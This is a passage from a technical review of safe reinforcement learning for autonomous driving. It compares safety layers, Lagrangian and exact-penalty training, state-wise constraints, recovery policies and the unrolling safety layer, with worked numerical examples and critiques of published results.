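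In such states, the layer computes corrections that the car cannot make. Full braking at 8 m/s² shortens the distance a car travels in 0.1 seconds by ½ × 8 × 0.1² metres, or 4 centimetres. Correcting a predicted breach of 1 metre in that time would take 25 times full braking. In the log, this failure appears as a long series of unchanged actions, then a sudden correction to full braking, then a violation.

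Dalal and colleagues address this problem by setting C tighter than the true limit, which leaves slack for corrections to start early. They argue that, with reasonable slack, even a physical system with inertia can stay safe through adjustments in one or a few steps. They used a slack of 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, in a corridor of width 1. A car at 108 km/h would need about 56 metres of slack, and a fixed slack of that size would also apply in a traffic jam.

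The slack should therefore depend on speed. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits a combined signal, which in its simplest form is

φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ ≤ 0

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed, ḋ the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the car is approaching), σ a small margin and k a time in seconds. The car must keep a gap of at least d_min + σ plus k times its closing speed. For the limit to be always achievable, k must be at least the top speed divided by the available braking. With 30 m/s and 8 m/s², this is 3.75 seconds, or 112 metres at top speed, which is twice the braking distance.

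That is cautious, but the signal responds to the brakes at once. Full braking for 0.1 seconds lowers the closing speed by 0.8 m/s, which changes φ by 3 metres but the gap by only 4 centimetres. A linear layer that used φ as its safety signal could therefore make useful corrections within the car's braking range, if the model included b(s). The paper's guarantee also depends on testing candidate actions in a simulator and on the assumption that obstacles are sparse enough for only one to be critical at a time.

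### Several limits at once

That assumption often fails in traffic. In the example with the 6-metre gap, suppose there is also a barrier 0.52 metres to the left. The car must stay at least 0.50 metres from it, and full left steering would bring the car 1 metre closer. The proposed action, straight ahead, satisfies this limit, but the corrected action steers left by 0.07 and leaves only 0.45 metres. The right action is about (−0.02, 0.63), where both limits are active, and the single-limit formula can't produce it. A typical sign of this failure is a correction that alternates between avoiding one obstacle and avoiding the other from one step to the next.

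Dalal and colleagues reply that only one obstacle is the closest at any time, and they saw no problems near corners. They also suggest treating the smaller of two distances as one signal, which gave similar results in a rough test on their simplest task. But this signal has a kink where the two distances are equal, so the linear model is likely to be least accurate where both obstacles matter.

Another solution is to try every combination of active limits. *CALOS* (2026) does this for a quadrotor drone with five limits. The drone's action has three parts, so at most three independent limits can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations. The method checks them in parallel and keeps the closest action that satisfies all five limits. A car with two-part actions and five limits would have only 16 combinations, so assuming that only one limit is active saves little computation.

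Checking combinations doesn't help if no action satisfies every limit. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, using three simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. They replaced the closed form with a numerical solver that handles all six limits together. There were no collisions under normal conditions. But 20.9 per cent of episodes included a problem with no solution when the agents could start in unsafe positions, and 56.7 per cent did when random disturbances pushed them after each step. Whenever a problem had no solution, the layer couldn't correct the action.

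Their remedy is to let each limit give way at a price. The layer adds a variable εᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit and solves

minimise ‖a − μ‖² + ρ Σ εᵢ subject to c̄ᵢ + gᵢᵀa ≤ Cᵢ + εᵢ

When the original problem has a solution, this gives the same action as long as the penalty weight ρ is larger than the problem's largest Lagrange multiplier. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues simply chose a high value, 1,000. The table gives the average number of collisions over 8,000 training episodes.

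| Condition | No layer | Strict limits | Limits that can give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starting positions | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Random disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

The improvement is large, but with unsafe starting positions the average reward fell from −94 without a layer to −136 with one, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues nevertheless say that the layer doesn't make it harder for the agents to reach their targets. Their procedure also adds exploration noise after the correction, which can make a corrected action unsafe again. Adding the noise before the correction would avoid this.

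A high penalty can also produce strange actions. At a gap of 3 metres, this layer would choose full braking and full left steering, because it gives 30 centimetres of extra gap more weight than any amount of steering. This is reasonable only if the road edge is also among the limits.

Adding a safety margin to the limit can make such conflicts more common. *Quadratic Programming for Continuous Control of Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that a wider margin can leave a vehicle between two obstacles with no permitted action. A car 2 metres wide between lorries 4 metres apart can keep a margin of 1 metre on each side, but not 1.2 metres. A margin that compensates for looking only a short way ahead on an open road may therefore be impossible to keep in dense traffic. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) includes the actuator range among the limits and,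 when they conflict, solves a softened problem that allows violations but penalises the square of each one.

### SafeRL-Kit's version and the binary cost

Zhang and colleagues changed the layer in several ways for SafeRL-Kit. They replaced the physical signal with their binary cost and used the cost of the previous step as the starting point:

c_t ≈ c_{t−1} + g(s_t)ᵀa_t

With one cost there is only one limit, so the closed form needs no assumption about which limit is active. The limit is 0.02 in the first SafeRL-Kit paper and 0.1 in the later one. The layer adds little computing time, since the policy and layer together took 0.8 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer, compared with 0.5 for the policy alone.

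Zhang and colleagues also train the model during reinforcement learning instead of beforehand, because the policy reaches states unlike those in the earlier data (distribution shift). Dalal and colleagues had found no benefit from continued training, but they worked with small closed regions. A car that steers at random will usually leave the road before it reaches motorway speed, so random driving teaches the model little about fast driving. Because an untrained model would make meaningless corrections, Zhang and colleagues begin with a warm-up period. They set it to 0.2, which presumably means that the layer is off for the first fifth of training, or 200,000 of the million steps on the driving task. This means giving up the original aim of avoiding violations throughout training.

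The binary cost gives the linear model very little to learn from. On most steps the cost is 0 before and after, so the recorded change is 0 whatever the car did. The best-fitting g(s) is therefore close to 0, and the layer tends to change actions very little before a collision. The formula would behave badly even with a useful g(s). After a safe step, it predicts a cost of 0 for a = 0, so the layer lets the car coast towards a lorry 3 metres ahead. After an unsafe step, such as a collision, c_{t−1} is 1, and with a limit of 0.1, gᵀa must be at most −0.9. If g = (0.05, 0.1) and the policy proposes (0, 1.0), the formula returns (−4, −7), which means extreme steering and braking far outside the range.

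Dalal and colleagues designed the method for smooth physical signals, which change measurably on almost every step. In SafeRL-Kit, the layer cut the cost rate on the driving task only from 3.81 to 2.59 per cent. This weak result is therefore evidence more about the version tested there than about the original. Someone building a car with lidar already has distance measurements and doesn't need to discard them.

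A designer who has only a binary cost can apply the quadratic program to predicted future cost instead. Zhao and colleagues describe a method of this kind, Lyapunov-based Policy Gradient, which approximates a learned long-term cost by a straight line around the proposed action:

Q_c(s, μ) + ∇Q_c(s, μ)ᵀ(a − μ) ≤ w

Here ∇Q_c is the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action, and w is the limit. This method accounts for costs beyond the next step and doesn't assume that zero action is harmless. Zhao and colleagues caution that the straight-line approximation still has significant error and that the learned cost function is usually imperfect, so the method can't guarantee safety at every state.

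## Training the policy under the constraint

A policy behind a safety layer can keep proposing full throttle towards a lorry as long as the layer corrects it. Constrained training changes the policy itself so that its own actions stay within the limit and the deployed car needs no extra calculation to correct them. Like a collision penalty, this training weights cost against reward, but it uses the predicted future cost Q_c, and most of the methods adjust the weight automatically until the policy meets the limit.

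### One multiplier for the whole policy

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight, the multiplier λ, changes during training. The off-policy version that Zhang and colleagues include in SafeRL-Kit solves

max over λ ≥ 0, min over θ, of E[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, and E is the average over states from the replay buffer. Training alternates between two updates:

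θ ← θ − η_θ · ∇_θ E[−Q + λQ_c]

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · E[Q_c − δ])

Here ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η_θ and η_λ are learning rates, which set the step sizes. The first update adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times predicted cost. The second raises λ when the average Q_c is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

This method limits the average of Q_c over the recorded states. If Q_c is 1 in 5 per cent of them and 0 in the others, the average is 0.05, which satisfies a limit of 0.1 even though the car is about to crash in one state out of 20. The average also includes states that only earlier, worse policies visited.

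### A multiplier for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which Zhang and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues, applies the limit to every state from which the car can still satisfy it. This requires a separate multiplier for each state. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network with weights ξ computes λ(s) from the state, and its last operation, softplus, keeps the output positive. The policy update is the same as before, with λ(s) in place of λ. The network's own update is

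ξ ← ξ + η_λ · ∇_ξ E[λ(s)(Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ)]

During training, the multiplier λ(s) rises in states that break the limit and falls elsewhere, so the penalty can be heavy at a busy junction and close to zero on an empty road. With a single multiplier, both situations get the same compromise weight.

In a state from which a crash is unavoidable, no action brings Q_c below δ, so the update keeps increasing λ(s). The replay buffer contains such states even though the theory excludes them.

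### Why the multipliers oscillate

Suppose a policy consists of a single number, the car's speed x, and its loss is ½(x − 30)². Without a limit, the policy would settle at 30 m/s, but the limit is 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, the loss falls at a rate of 10 per additional m/s, so the correct Lagrange multiplier is 10.

Training starts at 30 m/s with λ = 0. The multiplier rises as long as the speed is above the limit of 20 m/s, but the speed takes time to respond. When λ reaches 10, the car is still too fast, so λ continues to rise. By the time the speed reaches 20 m/s, λ is too high and pushes the speed below the limit. Then λ falls, and the cycle can repeat.

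The size of the swings depends on the ratio of the learning rates. If λ has ten times the learning rate of the speed, the speed drops to 14 m/s and later exceeds the limit again. With equal rates, it drops to 18.4 m/s. If λ has a quarter of the speed's learning rate or less, the speed falls to 20 m/s and no lower. For a flatter loss, (a/2)(x − 30)², the largest ratio that avoids dropping below 20 is a²/4, so with a = 0.1 the learning rate of λ can be at most 1/400 of the speed's. A real policy has many weights, and its loss is flat in some directions and steep in others, so nobody can calculate the right ratio in advance.

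Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier's learning rate to 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the policy's 0.0003. For FAC, they also updated the multiplier network every 12 steps and the policy every 2. When they raised the multiplier's learning rate, performance sometimes fell dramatically, and FAC was the more sensitive of the two methods.

If the multiplier λ rises slowly, the car stays above the cost limit for longer. When Q_c averages 0.2 and the limit is 0.1, each update at this learning rate adds one millionth to λ, so a million updates raise λ only from 0 to 1. The starting value therefore matters, and Zhang and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods are sensitive to it.

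*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with multiplier networks. First, a network that learns a high multiplier for one state also raises it for similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. Second, when the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, that region drops out of the training data, and the network can lose the high multipliers it had learned there even though the danger remains.

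### Replacing the multipliers with one fixed weight

Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids oscillating multipliers by having none. It relies on the exact penalty theorem, which compares two problems:

(P) minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

(Q) minimise f(x) + κ Σ max(0, gᵢ(x))

If κ is larger than every optimal multiplier of (P), both problems have the same solutions. Unlike a penalty on all cost, this penalty is zero wherever x respects the limits.

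In the speed example, the optimal multiplier is 10. With κ = 4, the penalised loss is ½(x − 30)² + 4·max(0, x − 20). Its minimum is at 26 m/s, so the policy breaks the 20 m/s limit by 6 m/s. The loss there is 8 + 24 = 32, compared with 50 at the limit. With κ = 12, the loss at 26 m/s is 8 + 72 = 80, and the minimum is at exactly 20 m/s. Raising κ to 100 doesn't change the solution.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for κ greater than or equal to the largest multiplier, but equality isn't enough. Minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0 has a multiplier of 1. With κ = 1, the penalised function −x + max(0, x) is 0 for every positive x, so every positive x minimises it despite violating the constraint. The theorem also requires conditions such as convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy, so it motivates using the penalty to train a driving policy but doesn't guarantee the result.

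EPO trains the policy to minimise

E[−Q(s, π(s)) + κ · max(0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ)]

with κ = 5 and δ = 0.1. In states where Q_c is within the limit, the update only improves reward. Elsewhere, it improves reward minus 5 times predicted cost. If an early policy responds to the penalty by parking, Q_c falls below δ, the penalty disappears, and the reward pushes the car to move again. A fixed penalty on all cost provides no such release.

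In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the cost sometimes failed to settle when κ was too small, but above a certain value of κ the learning curves were almost identical. They recommend setting κ above 5 and searching for the best value, but the right value depends on the scale of the reward. MetaDrive gives a reward of about one point per metre, so with κ = 5 a policy at the limit would accept another 0.1 of predicted cost to gain more than half a metre of progress. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, κ would also have to be ten times larger.

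### When no finite weight is enough

The theorem fails if the optimal multiplier is infinite. The simplest case is a state with no safe action. For the fast car 40 metres from the stationary lorry, full braking lowers Q_c only from 0.88 to 0.84. With κ = 5, this reduces the penalty by 0.2, equal to the reward for 20 centimetres of progress. A multiplier that kept growing in this state would eventually outweigh any loss of reward from braking. EPO's fixed κ rules out this escalation but makes training steadier.

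An infinite multiplier can also occur where a safe choice exists. If the task is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only permitted value is 0, but the slope of x² is also 0 there, so no finite multiplier can balance the slope of x. Minimising x + κx² instead gives x = −1/(2κ), which is −0.1 for κ = 5 and −0.01 for κ = 50, so the violation shrinks as κ grows but never disappears. Something similar could happen to a driving policy where the safety critic's output is nearly flat, so that a large change in the action raises the predicted cost only slightly.

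### Stabilising the multiplier network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues keep the multiplier for each state but change how the policy and the network learn. In their augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), the penalty in each state is

(1/2ρ) · [max(0, λ(s) + ρF)² − λ(s)²], with F = Q_c − δ

The slope of this penalty with respect to Q_c is max(0, λ(s) + ρF), so the penalty pushes the policy harder as soon as Q_c rises above the limit, before the multiplier has adjusted. In the speed example, ρ = 5 raises the curvature of the loss near the limit from 1 to 6. Oscillation then starts only when λ's learning rate is nine times that of the speed, rather than a quarter of it.

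The other change concerns the network. A gradient step on its weights alters λ(s) by different amounts in different states, and these amounts depend on the network's shape as well as on the violation. ALaM instead calculates a target for each state,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF),

and trains the network to match it by minimising the squared error. If the speed policy fully adapts after each such update, λ goes from 0 to 8.3 and then 9.7, while the speed goes from 21.7 to 20.3 m/s.

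Training takes four million steps, with SAC as the underlying algorithm. Every 200 steps, the multiplier network receives five small updates towards its targets. The weight ρ, capped at 5, grows by 1 per cent whenever the violation is too large. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also train two safety critics and use the higher estimate, which counteracts underestimation of cost.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle a track or run below a speed limit. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of reward and cost among eight methods. SAC with one multiplier and the SAC version of FAC oscillated strongly. Two methods designed to damp a single multiplier were steadier but often earned less reward. When the researchers trained ALaM's network by ordinary gradient steps instead of targets, it oscillated more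 and performed worse, which is good evidence that the targets matter.

The learned multipliers also increased around obstacles as a robot's speed rose, consistent with its longer braking distance. FAC's network gave high values almost everywhere at high speed.

None of the tasks involved traffic. The proof that ALaM converges assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, and that the network can match its targets exactly. Deep networks don't guarantee these conditions. In a state where violating the constraint is unavoidable, F stays positive, so each target is higher than the last, and ALaM has no upper limit on λ(s).

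### Adding a limit on the next few steps

Designers who can define dangerous states in advance can give the policy an earlier signal than a collision cost provides. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines two limits, each with a single multiplier. The long-term limit applies to expected total cost. The short-term limit requires the car's next five states to be acceptable under hand-written rules on speed, heading and time to collision. A validation network learns to output a value B that is at most 0 if all five states are acceptable and positive otherwise.

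The underlying algorithm is PPO, which normally reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage A, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. Hu and colleagues replace A with

A − λ_l · A_c − λ_s · B

where A_c is the corresponding advantage in cost, and λ_l and λ_s are the multipliers for the long and short terms. They update a multiplier only when the policy breaks its limit, so it can rise but not fall. This prevents a cycle but also means that training cannot undo an overshoot.

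The on-policy methods in the comparison were trained on 20 MetaDrive maps for ten million steps and tested on 20 others. The table shows their averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Completed trips | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71% ± 19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% ± 12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% ± 19 | 1.57 ± 1.06 |
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% ± 11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 |

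The cost is close to that of TRPO-Lagrangian, but the car completes more than three times as many trips. PPO-Lagrangian is the most informative comparison because it uses the same algorithm with only a long-term limit. Some of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian probably comes from the hand-written rules, which give the policy information about time to collision that a binary cost does not provide.

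Hu and colleagues also report a large advantage over the methods in SafeRL-Kit, but this comparison is weak. They probably copied their figures for those methods from the published SafeRL-Kit results, which match almost digit for digit. The SafeRL-Kit runs lasted one million steps, a tenth as long as Hu and colleagues' runs.

A further test covered four difficult road layouts, with 50 trips on each. With the new method, the car completed every trip on ramps, sharp left turns and intersections, and 94 per cent at roundabouts. EPO had lower costs than the new method at roundabouts (0.60 against 0.88) and intersections (0.46 against 0.64), but with it the car completed only 72 per cent of trips at roundabouts and 86 per cent at intersections. Hu and colleagues observed that the car often left the lane under EPO to avoid other vehicles. The results for PPO-Lagrangian are suspect because its cost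 is exactly 1.82 on three of the four layouts.

### Limiting the worst moment of a trip

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues, takes a different approach to the problem of having one limit per step. It replaces them all with a single limit on the expected maximum cost of a trip. Ordinary algorithms handle sums and not maximums, so SCPO adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state and uses a new cost signal:

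D_t = max(0, c_t − M_t)

If the costs of five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the values of D are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the maximum cost. The policy and critics need M, the highest cost so far, as an input because the same step can produce different values of D depending on the costs earlier in the trip.

With a binary cost, the maximum M is 1 if the trip contains any unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of an accident, however long the contact lasts. Later collisions don't increase M, so if trips continue after the first collision, training gives the policy no incentive to avoid a second. A designer should therefore end the trip at the first collision or use a graded cost, as Zhao and colleagues do for hazard zones, where the cost grows with the depth of the intrusion.

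SCPO builds on TRPO, which improves the policy in small steps. Each new policy must stay within a trust region around the old one. This means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, must not exceed a set value h. Within that region, SCPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that also satisfies

J_D + A_D + 2(H + 1) · ε · √(h/2) ≤ w

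J_D is the expected maximum cost under the old policy, and A_D is the predicted change in that cost, calculated from the old policy's trips. The last term on the left is a margin for errors in that prediction. It grows with the trip length H and with ε, the largest average change in cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Zhao and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected maximum cannot exceed the left-hand side, so it stays at or below w. They also prove a limit on how much reward one update can lose.

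The proof assumes exact quantities, but training estimates them from samples. If no policy satisfies the condition under these estimates, SCPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In one navigation task, the calculated bound was sometimes below the true value early in training. It then stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

The critic for D is hard to train because D is 0 on every step after the maximum occurs. Zhao and colleagues discard zero targets until there are as many zero targets as non-zero ones. Without this balancing, a simulated drone earned less reward and did not reach near-zero cost.

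The SCPO experiments covered 14 combinations of robots and obstacles, from a point on a plane to a humanoid with 17 controls, but none included traffic. In most of them, only SCPO came close to zero cost. The TRPO version of FAC was among the methods that did not. With SCPO, the humanoid had the lowest cost rate in its comparison but a higher cost per trip than with several other methods, because it took longer routes around hazards and so spent more steps on each trip.

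An expected maximum can hide rare disasters. If 99 trips out of 100 have a maximum cost of 0 and one reaches 5, the expected maximum is only 0.05. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore limit the expected maximum plus k times its variance. In this example the variance is about 0.25, so with k = 10 the limited quantity rises to about 2.5. They prove that a trip's maximum stays below this quantity with a probability of at least

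1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. The guarantee is weak if ψ is small. With ψ = 0.01, k must be about 100 for a probability of 99 per cent. With a binary cost, the method adds little to SCPO, because the accident probability p already determines the variance, p(1 − p).

A policy trained with SCPO still has accidents while it learns. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, prevent these accidents by training the policy behind a filter that corrects unsafe actions. For each step, they calculate how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the correction. SCPO then limits the maximum of this "imaginary cost" to zero, so the policy learns to act safely without the filter. They prove that if a policy starts in a safe state and incurs no imaginary cost, it follows the same trajectory with and without the filter. The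 method needs a simulator that exactly predicts the result of any action, but only during training.

### Switching to a recovery policy

Recovery RL pairs a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores the limit, with a recovery policy that only minimises risk. Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk with a version of the safety critic that satisfies

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ · E[Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

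The factor (1 − c_t) stops the sum at the first unsafe step, so Q_risk never exceeds 1. If a car is about to scrape a barrier for 50 steps, Q_c is about 39.5 but Q_risk is 1. The bound limits how far the critic can overestimate.

The car carries out the task policy's proposed action if that action's Q_risk is at most 0.1, and the recovery policy's action otherwise. Training stores both the proposed and the executed action. The task policy learns from each action it proposed and what happened next, even when the recovery policy overrode it, so that it doesn't keep proposing the same unsafe action. The original method ended each episode at the first violation, but Zhang and colleagues dropped this rule because their agents failed to learn to drive under it. They found that Recovery RL reduced cost less effectively than the constrained methods, and said errors in Q_risk were probably why.

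The switch is abrupt. The car may accelerate fully at a risk of 0.09 and brake fully at 0.11, whereas a projection would ease off the throttle slightly. This can leave the car stuck at the boundary. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and passing it means driving a short stretch with an estimated risk of 0.15. The task policy approaches until the risk reaches 0.1, the recovery policy brakes or backs away, and the task policy approaches again, without either policy getting the car past the van.

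If the risk estimate of 0.15 is too high, more training may not correct it, because the recovery policy always takes over before the car drives the stretch that would show the error. A designer can reduce the rapid switching between policies by returning control only once the risk has fallen well below 0.1, but the car may still not pass. In the test results, this failure appears as unfinished trips with a low safety cost.

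### Choosing a method

For a driving project with a binary cost and about a million simulator steps, EPO is the best starting point because it has one weight to set, κ, which is easy to check. If doubling κ lowers the cost, the original value was too small. This check is worth an extra run because the evidence for EPO's stability comes from its inventors.

A single multiplier λ is better suited to a limit on an average, such as energy use, or to a reward whose scale is hard to judge. The designer should plot λ during training and lower the learning rate if λ swings repeatedly. If λ is still rising when training ends, either training was too short or the policy can't meet the limit.

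A multiplier network is worth the added complexity if danger varies greatly from place to place, or if engineers want to use its output as a risk map. In either case, ALaM is a better choice than FAC if the project can run several million steps. SCPO needs simulation that takes little compute, since it discards its data after each update, and it works best with a graded cost or with trips that end at the first collision. A team that already trusts its own rules for time to collision can add them as a short-term limit.

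Recovery RL makes sense where stopping is acceptable, as it is for a delivery robot that can wait on the pavement for help. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

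## Combining a trained penalty with step-by-step correction

A policy trained with Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO) can still output an unsafe action, because its penalty weight κ may be too small, its networks make errors, and nothing checks the action before the car carries it out. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose the unrolling safety layer (USL), which trains the policy with EPO's penalty and then corrects each action in small steps. "Unrolling" means writing out a fixed number of optimisation steps as if they were extra layers of the network. USL had the lowest test cost rate on five of the six SafeRL-Kit tasks, all but the driving task.

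### How the layer corrects an action

In each state s, the policy proposes an action a_0. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to this proposal so that the car tries new actions. Because the noise comes before the correction, it can't make a corrected action unsafe again. If the safety critic's estimate Q_c(s, a_0) is at most δ, the car carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer repeats the step

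a_{k+1} = a_k − (η/Z_k) · ∇_a[Q_c(s, a_k) − δ]⁺

until Q_c is within the limit or it has taken K steps. Here [x]⁺ means max(0, x), and ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the action, which for a car consists of two slopes, one for steering and one for throttle. Subtracting the gradient moves the action in the direction in which Q_c falls fastest. Z_k is the size of the gradient's largest component. Dividing by it means that the part of the action with the most influence on Q_c always moves by exactly η, and the other parts move proportionately less. Zhang and colleagues use η = 0.05 and K = 20.

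The rescaling keeps the layer effective where the critic's output is nearly flat. For the car that can no longer stop before the lorry, EPO's penalty pushes only weakly towards braking, but the layer still takes full-size steps towards it. If the true slope is close to zero, however, the network's errors determine the direction of these full-size steps. The code must also handle the case where the limit is already met, because the gradient and Z_k are then both zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

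The layer can change any part of the action by at most Kη, which is 1 with these settings. Zhang and colleagues chose them so that the layer could reduce an action from 1 to 0. If throttle runs from 1 (full power) to −1 (full braking), the layer can turn full power into coasting, but not into braking. Going from full power to full braking in one correction requires Kη = 2, for example with K = 40.

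### A worked example

Suppose that in some state the safety critic's output is

Q_c = 0.05 + 0.1a₁ + 0.3a₂

where a₁ is steering and a₂ is throttle. The limit is δ = 0.1, and the policy proposes (0.2, 0.8), for which Q_c is 0.31.

The gradient is (0.1, 0.3), so Z is 0.3 and each step changes the action by −0.05 × (0.1, 0.3)/0.3, or about (−0.017, −0.05). This lowers Q_c by 0.0167. The required reduction is 0.21, which takes 13 steps:

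| Steps taken | Steering | Throttle | Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.310 |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.55 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.20 | 0.110 |
| 13 | −0.017 | 0.15 | 0.093 |

The exact projection, which is the closest action that meets the limit, is (−0.01, 0.17). USL moves along the same line but overshoots slightly because its last step has a fixed size. A smaller η reduces the overshoot but takes more steps.

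A real safety critic is nonlinear, and its output can have several local minima. Suppose that steering left around an obstacle leads to a narrow gap where Q_c falls no lower than 0.3, while the open lane on the right has a Q_c of 0.05. If the policy proposes a slight left turn, the correction steps lead into the gap rather than the open lane. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps don't always find the best action, and they rely on the trained penalty to make the policy's proposal a good starting point. This is the main reason for combining the two parts.

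### The origin of the idea in DC3

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) developed a similar method for optimisation problems with strict limits, such as planning power flows on an electrical grid. The network outputs some of the variables, and the grid's equations determine the rest. Gradient steps then reduce any remaining violations. Training calculates the loss after these steps and passes its gradient back through them, so the network learns to produce outputs that are good once corrected. Training uses few correction steps to keep this calculation manageable, but the finished system can use more.

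USL does not need to complete the action from equations, and it replaces DC3's squared penalty with the exact penalty. In the earlier example of a policy that prefers 30 m/s under a limit of 20 m/s, a squared penalty with a weight of 5 gives 20.9 m/s. A larger weight brings the speed closer to 20 m/s but never exactly to it. The exact penalty gives 20 m/s with any weight above 10.

The correction steps differ in a similar way. DC3 descends the squared violation, so its steps shrink as the action approaches the limit. With a step size of 0.05 in the worked example, each step would remove only 1 per cent of the violation, and Q_c would still be 0.27 after 20 steps. A much larger step size would work here, but the right size depends on the critic's slope. USL's rescaling removes that dependence.

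A more important difference is that Donti and colleagues have formulas for their limits, so a corrected plan that satisfies the formulas satisfies the limits. USL applies its limit to a network's estimate of future cost, and an action whose estimated cost is within the limit may still be dangerous.

### Training on the uncorrected action

In the pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues, the car carries out the corrected action and the replay buffer stores it. But the policy's loss is the same as EPO's, calculated on the uncorrected action π(s). The safety critic's target, c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)), also uses the uncorrected action. USL in this form is EPO with a filter on the actions the car carries out. When Donti and colleagues similarly leave the correction out of DC3's training, they treat the result as a weakened version of their method.

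Using the uncorrected action in the loss means that the policy has to learn to be safe without the correction. If the loss used the corrected action instead, it would contain no penalty whenever the correction succeeded, so the policy could keep proposing full throttle towards the lorry.

The choice creates a mismatch for the safety critic, because Q_c estimates what would happen if the car followed the uncorrected policy from the next step onwards. Suppose this policy would hit a lorry in 20 steps but the layer would prevent the collision. Q_c is already far above the limit, although the corrected car is in little danger, so the layer intervenes earlier than necessary. The mismatch therefore tends to reduce reward more than it reduces safety.

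The critic must also estimate the cost of actions that are missing from the buffer. If the layer always replaces full throttle near a lorry, the buffer contains no examples of it. When the critic underestimates the cost of such an action, training corrects the error, because the layer lets the action through, the car crashes, and the buffer records the cost. An overestimate can persist, as it can in Recovery RL, because the layer keeps replacing the action.

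A diagram by Zhang and colleagues places the loss after the correction, as in DC3, which appears to contradict the pseudocode. Anyone building on their SafeRL-Kit code should check whether the loss uses the action from before or after the correction, because the two versions train the policy differently.

The pseudocode for stochastic policies has another apparent error. It adds SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, to the safety critic's target. The critic sums this bonus over future steps, so with γ = 0.99, an average bonus of 0.001 per step would raise Q_c by 0.1, which is the entire limit.

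### The contribution of each part

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty and the correction separately on two tasks. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot earns reward for running forward but incurs a cost when it exceeds 1.5 m/s. In PathTracking, a drone follows a circular path and incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted rectangle. The cost rates in the table come from tests after training.

| Version | SpeedLimit return | SpeedLimit cost rate | PathTracking return | PathTracking cost rate |
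|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and correction | 966 | 0.63% | 242 | 0.09% |
| Penalty alone | 1,016 | 5.05% | 242 | 0.49% |
| Correction alone | 989 | 38.87% | 212 | 0.62% |
| Neither | 1,382 | 95.34% | 245 | 24.20% |

On SpeedLimit, adding step-by-step correction to the trained penalty cut the cost rate by a factor of eight and the return by 5 per cent. It also lowered the cost rate over all of training from 2.53 to 0.63 per cent, or from about 12,700 to 3,200 unsafe steps out of 500,000.

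The correction alone did badly on SpeedLimit. Zhang and colleagues explain that an ordinary policy runs so far above the speed limit that gradient steps from its actions may never reach a safe one. The critic's target probably adds to the problem. If the uncorrected policy would break the speed limit on nearly every later step, Q_c is far above its limit of 0.1 whatever the robot does now, so the layer takes all 20 steps every time. On PathTracking, this constant correction seems to have kept the drone inside the rectangle but lowered its return by 13 per cent.

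The PathTracking cost rates in this test are uncertain because the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues reports about twice those values for the same task (0.17 per cent for USL and 48.40 per cent for the unconstrained policy), although the cost rates during training agree. If all four values in the table should be doubled, the ranking stands, but the correction alone has a cost rate of 1.24 per cent, not less than 1 per cent as Zhang and colleagues say.

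Neither task involves traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how much the correction adds for a car. It also doesn't show whether a policy trained with the layer stays safe if the layer fails, because the policy in the "penalty alone" row was trained without one.

### Number of steps, penalty weight and computing time

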